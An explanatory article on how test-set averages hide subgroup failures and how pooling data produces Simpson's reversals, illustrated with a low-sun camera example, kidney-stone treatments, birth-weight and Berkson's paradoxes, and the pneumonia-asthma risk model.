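# How test-set averages hide failures on classes of operating conditions and reverse correlations

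## How a test-set average is built and what it leaves out

A test-set average is a machine-learning model's average performance over a set of test cases, with each case usually counting once. Developers publish it as an accuracy or error rate and commonly use it to rank competing models. The average is convenient and is the right measure for some purposes, but a model can score well on average while failing on a whole class of conditions that it will meet in use. Pooling unlike cases can also reverse a comparison between two systems, or the apparent relation between an input and an outcome.

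### From test cases to one number

A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing out its rules. Most commonly, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the correct answer. Developers test the model on pairs of this kind, called test cases, by running it on each input and comparing its output with the answer. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual routine, in which the evaluator scores each case, for instance 1 for a correct classification and 0 for an incorrect one, and then condenses the scores into a few summary figures. If every score is 1 or 0, their average is the accuracy, and the error rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

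A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers set some cases aside before training and test the model only on those. This is called a held-out test. These cases normally come from the same source as the training data, because developers usually gather one large collection and split it at random.

People usually justify trusting such a test by assuming that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every case comes from the same population, with the same chance of being of any given kind. "Independent" means that knowing one case gives no information about which case comes next. Photographs picked by lottery from a huge archive very nearly meet both conditions. Fifty successive frames from one video are not independent, since each frame closely resembles the last. If training cases, test cases and future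 cases all meet the i.i.d. assumption, the error rate on the test set estimates the error rate on future cases, and the estimate tends to get closer as the test set grows.

Cross-validation tests on all the data without testing any model on its own training examples. The developer divides the data into equal parts, called folds. With 10,000 images and ten folds, each fold holds 1,000 images. The developer trains a model on nine folds and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this with a new model and a different fold left out until each fold has been the test set once. The reported figure is the average of the ten results, so each image counts once, as in an ordinary held-out test.

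### The average as a weighted sum

Test cases differ in ways that can greatly affect a model's performance. A subgroup is any set of test cases that share a property, whether or not anyone recorded that property. Examples are scans from one machine and recordings of speakers with one accent. A scenario class is a subgroup defined by operating conditions, such as driving into low sun or approaching a stopped school bus.

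Suppose that every test case belongs to exactly one subgroup. Let p_g be the share of the test set that falls in subgroup g, let R_g be the error rate within that subgroup, and let R be the error rate overall. Then

R = Σ p_g R_g

where Σ means "add up over all the subgroups". The identity is exact and involves no assumption about the model. It merely restates that the total number of errors is the sum of the errors in the parts.

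A hypothetical camera system for detecting vehicles on the road ahead is tested on 10,000 images. Of these, 9,800 show ordinary daylight, and the system gets 1% of them wrong (98 errors). The other 200 show the road in low sun, and it gets 40% of those wrong (80 errors). The overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% = 1.78%, or 178 errors in 10,000 images. The developer could truthfully advertise an accuracy above 98%, although about 45% of the errors come from 2% of the images.

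### Masking

Masking occurs when a system has a good average but performs poorly on a subgroup, because the subgroup has little weight in the average. No term in the identity's sum is negative, so R_g cannot exceed R divided by p_g, which limits how much an average can mask. For the camera system that limit is 1.78% / 2% = 89%. A system that got every daylight image right and 178 of the 200 low-sun images wrong would have the same published error. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) gives the extreme case, with 90 test cases from group A, all correct, and 10 from group B, all wrong, so overall accuracy is 90%.

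Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) define the same condition formally in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They treat the population as a mixture of groups in different proportions and use the term "representation disparity" for cases where average risk (expected error or loss) is low but the worst-off group's risk is high because that group is small. Burnell and colleagues cite a real system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time.

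That breakdown was possible because somebody had thought sex and skin type were relevant and had the labels. *BehaviorBox*, a 2025 paper on comparing language models, stresses that the relevant groups are often hard to know in advance, and *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, includes recording devices and scanning protocols among the properties that can matter. Recorded labels can also miss differences in accuracy. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart in medical images ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across subgroups defined by recorded metadata, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across subgroups that the researchers discovered in the data. Some of the wider spread may reflect how common the condition was, since its frequency in the discovered subgroups ranged from 8% to 61%. As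 *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out, though, samples quickly become small when evaluators divide the data by several properties at once, and a handful of cases gives only a rough estimate of a class's error.

The low-sun class has a counterpart on real roads. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, after four crashes in which, according to NHTSA, conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the conditions that impaired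 its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

We can't compute an error rate from the nine crashes without knowing how far the cars drove in glare. NHTSA also believes that such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

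### When the mix in use is different

Masking can occur even when the test set matches actual use perfectly. If low sun makes up 2% of driving, then 1.78% is the correct overall error to expect, but the error in low sun is still 40%. A separate problem arises when the shares in the test set differ from the shares in use. Suppose that customers in a northern country commute at dawn and dusk, and 20% of the images their cars process have low sun. With the same model and the same error within each class, the overall error in use is then 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 40% = 8.8%, almost five times the published figure.

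The average can also rise without any change in a model's ability. Burnell and colleagues point out that the face classifier's accuracy would shoot up if evaluators retested it on light-skinned faces alone. In *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng imagines a speech recogniser that few British speakers have tested. Its average accuracy is high until the product becomes popular in the United Kingdom, and then it plummets. To correct for such changes, an evaluator needs to know the error in each class, not just the average. The evaluator can then put the right shares into the identity, provided that the low-sun images in use are about as difficult as those in the test set.

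This problem matters in practice when a developer has to choose between two versions of the camera system. A new version might cut the daylight error from 1% to 0.5% but raise the low-sun error from 40% to 60%.

| | Share of test set | Error, first version | Error, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 98% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Low sun | 2% | 40% | 60% |
| Test-set average | | 1.78% | 1.69% |
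| Average if low sun is 20% of use | | 8.8% | 12.4% |

The new version makes 49 fewer errors in daylight and 40 more in low sun, so its test-set average is better, and a team that relies on that average will release it. But if low sun makes up more than about 2.4% of use, the new version makes more errors than the old one. That threshold is only slightly above the 2% in the test set.

This is still masking, but the average hides changes in error instead of levels of error, because one class got better and the other got worse. In Simpson's reversal, a relation holds in every subgroup but has the opposite sign when the subgroups are pooled, as happened in a well-known comparison of kidney-stone treatments. The reversal requires the things being compared to have different mixes of cases. It cannot occur when two versions run on the same images, because both then have the same shares p_g, and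 lower error in every class must give lower error overall.

### Why training on the average neglects rare classes

An average is used to judge a finished model, and usually to train it as well. The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples, where loss is a numerical penalty for a bad prediction. If the training images have the same mix as the test images, 98% daylight and 2% low sun, a one-point change in the daylight error rate affects the average error as much as a 49-point change in the low-sun error rate. When reducing errors in one condition increases them in the other, training will therefore nearly always favour daylight.

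A sufficiently large model might get both classes right, and modern neural networks are often large enough to fit every training example. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) examined such networks. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, places photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds mostly over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The link between background and bird type is a spurious correlation, meaning a relation that helps prediction in the training data but fails under other conditions. With ordinary settings, the network fitted the training images essentially perfectly in every group. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) was 60.0%. On a dataset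 of celebrity faces, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

In this situation, training error in the rare group is already close to zero, so minimizing average loss can do little more to reduce it, and the failure appears only on new cases. Sagawa and colleagues then applied a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, which kept the network from fitting all the training examples. Fitting some classes better now meant fitting others worse. Training on average loss left the worst group at 35.7% accuracy on the training images and 21.3% on new ones, while the test average was still 95.7%.

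With the same penalty, training to minimise the worst group's loss instead of the average loss raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%, with an average accuracy of 96.6%. On the celebrity faces the gain was similar, but average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 93.5%. Poor accuracy on the worst group is therefore largely avoidable, at least where developers know the groups beforehand, because this method needs a group label for every training example.

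Neglect of a group can also worsen with retraining. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service that retrains on data from its current users, where users leave in proportion to the errors they experience. Two groups began at equal size, with similar and high accuracy. Chance fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, the retrained model then fit the larger group better, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data. An average over the remaining users would barely reflect the loss.

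### Equal weights are a choice

A test-set average need not give every test case equal weight. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) criticises standard testing for treating all examples as equal. Equal weights make the average most sensitive to failures on common cases and least sensitive to failures on rare ones. They also ignore context, so a test of a stop-sign detector normally takes no account of whether there are pedestrians or cyclists in the picture. The paper also criticises standard testing for treating all failures as equal. For a self-driving car, misclassifying a pedestrian counts the same as misclassifying a can on the street.

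This matters because rare conditions can also be the dangerous ones, and the average then gives little weight to the most harmful errors. If each low-sun error in the camera system counts as c daylight errors, the old version has a weighted error total of 98 + 80c and the new version 49 + 120c, so the new version is worse once c exceeds about 1.2. The old version is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks that missing a vehicle in blinding light is at least a quarter more harmful than missing one in ordinary daylight, even though its average is worse.

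Choosing c is harder than it looks because somebody has to put a number on harm. Ng gives the milder example of a search engine, whose users forgive a mediocre answer to "apple pie recipe" but lose trust if a search for "youtube" does not lead to YouTube. He says that weighting test examples by importance can address this in theory but does not always work in practice. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends a more modest remedy, which is to report worst-group performance alongside the average. Readers must still weigh the harms themselves, but they have the figure for the class in question.

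According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), standard industry leaderboards rarely include subgroup figures. Outsiders could calculate these figures if developers released the score for every test case. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

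## Kidney-stone treatments: a comparison that reverses when patients are pooled

When two systems or treatments have handled different mixes of cases, the worse one can have the better overall average. The best-known real example is a study of kidney-stone treatments. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) looked for the most successful and cost-effective treatment. In open surgery, the surgeon cuts through to the kidney and removes or breaks the stone. In percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery, the surgeon extracts the stone through a small incision with a telescopic instrument. The study counted a treatment as a success if the stones had gone, or had shrunk to less than 2 mm, after three months.

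Open surgery succeeded more often than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones. When the two groups are pooled, keyhole surgery has the higher success rate, at 289 of 350 patients (83%) against 273 of 350 (78%). It also cost about half as much, £1,861 against £3,500, so on these totals it looks like the obvious choice.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
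| Keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better on both small and large stones but worse overall. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, take the figures for each stone size from two tables in the original article, and the counts add up to the published totals.

### How the totals come apart

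Large stones are harder to treat, and open surgery got most of them. According to *Confounding*, a 2018 post on the website of the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications except in patients with very large stones. Only 25% of the open-surgery patients had small stones, against 77% of the keyhole patients. Each total is a weighted sum of the kind used for test-set averages, but the two sums use different weights:

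Open surgery: 0.249 × 93.1% + 0.751 × 73.0% = 78.0%

Keyhole surgery: 0.771 × 86.7% + 0.229 × 68.8% = 82.6%

Stone size is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and so distorts the relation between them. *Simpson's Paradox*, a letter to a psychiatric journal, attributes surprise at the reversal to an intuitive temptation to average rates. A reader who sees rates of 93% and 73% expects a pooled rate of about 83%, which would be right if the groups were the same size.

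A little algebra separates the effect of the treatment from the effect of the mix. Let p_g be the share of open-surgery patients in subgroup g and a_g their success rate, and let q_g and b_g be the same quantities for keyhole surgery. Then keyhole surgery's overall lead is

Σ q_g b_g − Σ p_g a_g = Σ q_g (b_g − a_g) + Σ (q_g − p_g) a_g

The term Σ q_g (b_g − a_g) compares the treatments within each stone size and equals −5.9 percentage points. The term Σ (q_g − p_g) a_g measures how much keyhole surgery gained from having easier patients and equals +10.5 points. Their sum is keyhole surgery's 4.6-point lead in the totals. A reversal happens when the gain from having easier patients outweighs a disadvantage in every subgroup.

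Different mixes of patients don't always produce a reversal. A treatment's overall success rate must lie between its best and worst subgroup rates, so if open surgery's rate on large stones had been above keyhole surgery's rate on small ones, no mix of patients could have reversed the order. Nickerson and Brown also use a condition from the statistician Jerome Cornfield, under which a two-valued confounder can reverse a gap only if its own association with the outcome is larger than the gap. Across both treatments, the success rate was 16 points higher for small stones than for large ones, well above the 5-point gap between the treatments. The study's third main treatment, which breaks up stones with shockwaves, succeeded in 98% of small-stone cases, 81% of large-stone cases and 92% of all cases. It had a higher success rate than both kinds of surgery in each group and overall, even though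 its mix of patients differed from both of theirs.

One remedy is to weight the stone sizes the same way for both treatments. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses the mix among all 700 surgical patients, 51% small stones and 49% large. With those weights, the success rate is 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for keyhole surgery, nearly the reverse of the pooled rates.

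### How secure the medical result is

The reversal is arithmetically exact, but it is fairly weak evidence that open surgery was better. Open surgery leads by 6.4 points on small stones, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 3.4 points, and by 4.3 points on large stones, with a standard error of about 5.9. Chance could easily account for the large-stone gap and could plausibly account for the small-stone gap.

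Open surgery is also a mixture of several operations. *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention* (Loukas and Chung, 2023) lists results for separate operations but leaves out ureterolithotomy, the surgical removal of a stone from the tube that drains the kidney. Subtracting the listed counts from the open-surgery totals leaves 43 patients, all with small stones and all successfully treated. Without these patients, open surgery succeeded in 38 of 44 small-stone cases, or 86.4%, against 86.7% for keyhole surgery. Open surgery then no longer leads on small stones, so the strict reversal disappears. Whether these patients belong in the comparison depends on whether keyhole surgery was a realistic option for them, which the success counts don't show.

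*Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) used the study as an example. Charig, one of the study's doctors, did not fully accept the statisticians' reading and replied in a letter headed "Multiple regression would confound the clinicians".

### When two AI systems can show a reversal

As with the two versions of the camera system, a reversal is impossible if two AI systems run on the same test cases and each case counts once. The difference between their averages is then

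Σ p_g a_g − Σ p_g b_g = Σ p_g (a_g − b_g)

where p_g is now the share of test cases in subgroup g, and a_g and b_g are the two systems' accuracies there. If the first system is more accurate in every subgroup, every term with any weight is positive, so the sum is positive. This holds for any way of dividing up the cases. It also holds when some cases count for more than others, as long as both systems get the same weights and the subgroup figures use them too. A system with the better average must therefore be better in at least one subgroup. It can still be much worse in another, as the new camera version was in low sun, so masking remains possible.

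The guarantee fails if the evaluator scores the systems on different cases, which can happen even when both receive the same test. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Model A answers all of them and gets 95 easy and 60 hard questions right, an accuracy of 77.5%. Model B gets 90 of the easy questions right, declines 80 of the hard ones and gets 10 of the remaining 20 right. If the evaluator ignores declined questions, Model B's accuracy is 100 out of 120, or 83.3%. Model B has the higher score even though Model A did better on both the easy questions (95% against 90%) and the hard ones each model answered (60% against 50%). Counting declined questions as wrong would give easy and hard questions equal weight for both models and lower Model B's score to 50%, but it would also treat declining as no better than a wrong answer.

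Records from actual use have the same weakness, because users and operators decide which cases each system gets. Nickerson and Brown mention a comparison across five cities in which Alaska Airlines had a higher share of on-time flights than America West in every city but a lower share overall. Crash rates can mislead in the same way when the cars being compared drive on different roads.

Reversals can also occur when two models are tested on identical cases, if the metric is not a simple average. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that accuracy on a whole test set always equals the average of its case-by-case values, but that several other common metrics lack this property. One is precision, the share of a model's positive outputs that are correct. Its denominator is the number of cases the model flagged, so the same group of cases can have different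 weights in two models' overall precision.

Suppose that two models look for a disease in the same scans from two hospitals:

| | Hospital 1: correct flags | Hospital 2: correct flags | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 of 10 (90%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 54% |
| Model B | 72 of 90 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 76% |

Model A is more precise at both hospitals but less precise overall, because most of its flags come from the hospital where both models have low precision. A comparison of recall, the share of diseased patients that a model finds, can't reverse this way, because the number of diseased patients at each hospital doesn't depend on the model. A comparison of pooled AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one) can also reverse, because pooled AUC also compares positive cases from one subgroup with negative cases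 from another.

### From Yule to Blyth

*Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces the effect to the statisticians Karl Pearson, in 1899, and Udny Yule, in 1903. It is named after Edward Simpson, whose 1951 article contains an invented medical example. Nickerson and Brown point out that the numbers in this example don't reverse. Treated men died less often than untreated men (38% against 43%), and treated women less often than untreated women (56% against 60%). Pooling the sexes removes the difference, because half of all treated patients and half of all untreated patients died.

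Simpson took the counts for this example from an earlier one in the article, about a pack of 52 cards that a baby had been playing with. The cards were classed as court or plain, red or black, and dirty or clean, instead of by treatment, survival and sex. In the full pack, half of the court cards and half of the plain cards are red, so colour and type are unrelated. They appear related within the dirty cards and within the clean ones only because the baby had preferred red cards and court cards. The numbers are the same in both examples, but the split figures seem to be the right ones for the patients, while the pooled figures are clearly right for the cards.

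The statistician Colin Blyth named the effect Simpson's paradox in a 1972 paper, *On Simpson's Paradox and the Sure-Thing Principle*. The sure-thing principle, from decision theory, is that someone who would prefer an option whether or not an event happens should prefer it without knowing whether it will. A doctor who prefers open surgery for both small and large stones should therefore prefer it before a scan shows the stone's size, but the pooled figures seem to contradict this.

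### Which table to believe

In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1981), Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick argued that a prediction about a new case should come from past cases with which it is exchangeable. A person regards a set of cases as exchangeable if swapping any of them would not change what that person expects.

In their example, 20 of 40 treated patients recovered, against 16 of 40 untreated patients, so treatment looks helpful. But it looks harmful for men (60% recovery against 70%) and for women (20% against 30%). Three-quarters of the treated patients were men, who recovered more often with or without treatment. A new patient whose sex is unknown isn't exchangeable with that mostly male group, because treating a patient doesn't make the patient more likely to be a man. Within each sex, a new patient is exchangeable with the earlier patients, so the doctor should use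 the figures for each sex and withhold the treatment.

Lindley and Novick then reused the same counts in an example about plants. White and black varieties replaced the treated and untreated patients, high yield replaced recovery, and tall and short plants replaced men and women. Most white plants grew tall, and a new white plant probably will too. It is therefore exchangeable with the white plants already measured, so a farmer should use the pooled figures and plant the white variety.

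The computer scientist Judea Pearl reaches the same answers but argues that they depend on causal knowledge, in this case that a plant's variety influences its height but a treatment does not influence a patient's sex. Lindley and Novick had deliberately avoided discussing causes because they did not think the concept was well defined. But it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether the new plant is exchangeable with the old ones without a view about what makes plants tall.

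Pearl's rule, the back-door criterion, sets two requirements for the variables used to split the data. They must block every non-causal path between the treatment and the outcome, such as the one that runs through a shared cause, and the treatment must not affect any of them. If a variable s meets both requirements, the success rate to expect from giving everyone treatment T is

P(success | do(T)) = Σ_s P(success | T, s) P(s)

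where do(T) means that somebody imposes the treatment instead of merely observing who received it. The weights P(s) describe the whole population and are the same for every treatment, as in the calculation that gave 83.3% and 77.9%. On Pearl's account, the sure-thing principle is safe as long as the choice doesn't change the proportions of the subgroups.

Stone size cannot be a consequence of treatment, because it was fixed before treatment began. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) explains that it influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patient's recovery, so the table split by stone size is closer to the truth than the pooled one. However, *Confounding* suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon could also have affected both the choice and the result, and that allowing for it might reverse the conclusion again.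 The published counts are not enough to tell whether it would. Choosing treatments at random would remove this worry, since nothing about the patient or the surgeon could then influence the choice.

### Splitting by a consequence

The low birth-weight paradox shows why the treatment must not affect the variable used to split the data. Smoking during pregnancy harms babies and makes them lighter, and light babies die more often than heavier ones. Yet among light babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers didn't.

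Suppose 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers each have one baby. In each group, 100 babies have a serious defect that makes them light and kills 20 of them. Among the other babies, smoking doubles the risk of death from 1% to 2%, whatever their weight. It also raises the number of light babies without the defect from 200 to 900.

| | Light babies | Heavier babies | All babies |
|---|---|---|---|
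| Non-smokers | 22 of 300 died (7.3%) | 97 of 9,700 died (1.0%) | 119 of 10,000 died (1.2%) |
| Smokers | 38 of 1,000 died (3.8%) | 180 of 9,000 died (2.0%) | 218 of 10,000 died (2.2%) |

Smoking protects nobody in this example, but a doctor who looked only at light babies would think it lowers their risk. A third of the non-smokers' light babies have the defect, compared with a tenth of the smokers', because smoking has added many light babies without the defect. The pooled column gives the right answer about the harm of smoking. Splitting the babies by weight is misleading, although this isn't strictly a Simpson's reversal because the relation doesn't reverse in both weight groups.

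Berkson's paradox has the same source. Joseph Berkson showed in 1946 that two unrelated conditions can appear related among hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must have had some other reason to be admitted, possibly an inflamed gallbladder, so in hospital records diabetes can seem to protect against gallbladder disease.

The way developers collect test data can create such a pattern. Suppose that a driver brakes hard in 10% of 1,000 video clips and a warning system raises an alert in 10%, independently of the braking. The developer keeps only the 190 clips with hard braking, an alert or both. The system raised an alert in 10% of the kept clips where the driver braked hard and in all of the others. It therefore appears less likely to raise an alert when there is a real hazard, although its alerts were unrelated to hazards in the original 1,000 clips.

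In a comparison of AI systems, weather and camera type are safe to split by in this respect because the systems can't influence them. Answer length and stated confidence are outputs of the systems, so splitting by them can compare one system's hard cases with another's easy ones.

Even so, splitting by a consequence is sometimes right, because the choice also depends on the question. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants, and correcting for department revealed a small bias in favour of women. An applicant's sex may well influence the choice of department, so the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for department when measuring the total effect of sex on admission. But testing whether departments treated men and women differently requires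 comparing applicants to the same department, and even that comparison can mislead if the men and women differed in other ways.

The pooled success rates are also useful for predicting the outcome for a study patient whose doctors had already chosen the treatment. Someone who knows only that the patient had keyhole surgery should put the chance of success at 83%, because keyhole patients mostly had small stones. But a surgeon deciding how to treat the next patient needs the success rates for each stone size.

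## Pneumonia patients with asthma: a correlation with the wrong sign for its use

A model that accurately predicts how patients fared under their usual treatment can be a bad basis for deciding how to treat the next patient. In a project from the 1990s, models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, but it probably arose because hospitals gave asthma patients more intensive care. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers noticed the problem before anyone used the models on patients.

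### The data and the models

The project aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable than a hospital stay. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. The researchers had records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, each with 46 variables such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. They picked 9,847 patients at random for training and tested the models on the other 4,352. About 11% of all the patients died.

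The eight models included a neural network, a rule learner and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Each model picked a given share of the test patients as likely survivors, and the researchers counted how many of those patients died. When the models picked about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those picked died. For shares between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

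*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports a clearer advantage for neural networks when AUC is the measure. On another of the project's datasets, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients, the neural network led logistic regression by only about 0.02.

### How the asthma rule came to light

The rule learner was less accurate than the neural network, but people could read its rules. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used one program to generate a large set of rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk", and a second to select the rules with the lowest total cost of errors.

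With both kinds of error weighted equally, the selected rules were right for 90% of test patients, but they labelled 99% of patients low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When wrongly labelling a patient low risk was weighted 30 times as heavily as the opposite error, accuracy fell to 45%, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients labelled low risk died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%. Weighting missed deaths more heavily could not expose a fault in how the rules treated asthma, though, because asthma patients did die less often in hospital.

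According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the researchers assumed the neural network had too.

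To address the asthma pattern, the researchers could have retrained the neural network without the asthma patients or without the asthma variable. But they rejected the network because they could not inspect it for similar patterns that nobody had thought of. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to associate pregnancy with low risk and could recommend sending them home. In logistic regression, a researcher can see each weight and change the one for asthma from negative to positive, or to zero. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC.

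Most of this story comes from the 2015 account by Caruana, who also co-wrote the 1997 paper. The papers of 1995 and 1997 list asthma as a variable but do not report the rule. The pattern itself is well supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients. The explanation is less certain, since the 46 variables don't include the level of care. Admission decisions could also have contributed, as another example of Berkson's paradox. The database covers only hospital patients, so if doctors admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia than other patients, those with asthma would have died less often even with ordinary care.

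### Why a held-out test rewards the wrong sign

The test patients came from the same hospitals and years as the training patients, and doctors had treated them in the same way. If asthma patients died less often in the training set because of their care, they should have died less often in the test set too, so a model that predicted a lower risk for them would score better than one that predicted a higher risk. More records from the same source would only have made the pattern look more certain.

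Dividing the test set into subgroups can expose failures that an average hides, but it would not have revealed this fault. A model that predicts few deaths among asthma patients can be accurate for the asthma patients in the test set, because few of them died.

The fault is in the estimand, the quantity that the researchers needed to estimate. For a patient with characteristics x, the models estimated

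P(death | x)

under whatever care the hospital chose to give. A doctor deciding whether to send the patient home needs

P(death | x, do(home))

which is the risk if the doctor imposes treatment at home. The researchers knew about this gap. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that any model built from the database had really learned to predict "low risk for inpatient mortality". Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption needed to close the gap, namely that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. For asthma patients, that assumption probably fails.

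### How the care can reverse the correlation

An invented example shows how a dangerous condition can look protective when patients who have it get intensive care more often. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. It gives intensive care to 950 of the asthma patients but only 100 of the others. For simplicity, suppose the hospital chooses these patients at random within each group, so they are no sicker than the rest of their group.

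| | Intensive care | Ward care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 57 of 950 died (6%) | 15 of 50 died (30%) | 72 of 1,000 died (7.2%) |
| No asthma | 4 of 100 died (4%) | 108 of 900 died (12%) | 112 of 1,000 died (11.2%) |

Asthma raises the risk of death at each level of care, but asthma patients have a lower death rate overall, so the input-target correlation (the relation between an input and the outcome the model must predict) is reversed. We can use covariance to measure how much the care contributed. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

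Let X be 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 otherwise, let Y be 1 for a patient who dies and 0 otherwise, and let G be the level of care. Then

Cov(X,Y) = E[Cov(X,Y|G)] + Cov(E[X|G], E[Y|G])

where E means an average over patients. The term E[Cov(X,Y|G)] is the average covariance within the levels of care. The other term, Cov(E[X|G], E[Y|G]), measures whether levels of care with a larger share of asthma patients also have a higher death rate.

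Within intensive care the covariance is 0.0017, and within ward care it is 0.0090. Since 52.5% of patients received intensive care, the average is

0.525 × 0.0017 + 0.475 × 0.0090 = +0.0052

In intensive care, 90.5% of patients have asthma and 5.8% die. In ward care, 5.3% have asthma and 12.9% die. The covariance between the levels of care is therefore

0.525 × 0.475 × (0.905 − 0.053) × (0.058 − 0.129) = −0.0152

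The total is −0.0100. The relation between the levels of care is almost three times as strong as the relation within them, so it determines the total's sign.

A linear model with asthma as its only input gives it a weight equal to the covariance divided by the variance of X, which is −0.0100 / 0.25 = −0.04, so the model predicts a risk four percentage points lower for asthma patients. If the developer adds the level of care as an input, the weight on asthma becomes about +0.075. On new patients treated in the same way, however, the asthma-only model has an AUC of about 0.56. Changing its weight from negative to positive would lower the AUC to 0.44, so correcting the sign would seem to make the model worse than guessing.

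In the real data, the effect of asthma is mixed with the effect of the care that asthma patients received, which is called confounding by treatment. The data are a Simpson's reversal only if asthma is a risk factor at every level of care, and nobody can check this with the 46 variables. The term "confounding" is also slightly loose, because care does not influence who has asthma. Asthma influences care, so splitting patients by care means splitting them by a consequence of asthma.

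That split could mislead in a real hospital, where care isn't assigned at random. Suppose doctors sent asthma patients to intensive care as a precaution, but sent other patients there only when they were severely ill. Asthma patients could then have the lower death rate even within intensive care, and the correlation would still have the wrong sign. Separating the effect of asthma from the effect of care would also require good measurements of how ill each patient was.

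### When predictions change the treatment

The model's predictions can do harm once a hospital acts on them. If the hospital in the invented example moved all 1,000 asthma patients to ward care because the model predicted a low risk for them, about 300 would die instead of 72. The model's AUC would fall from 0.56 to about 0.36, because the patients it ranks as safer would now die more often. Monitoring after deployment would reveal the mistake, but only through the extra deaths.

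Monitoring can fail completely when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prognosis but respond best to radiotherapy. The policy therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most, and they die sooner, as the model predicted. The gap in survival between the groups widens, so the model still separates them well.

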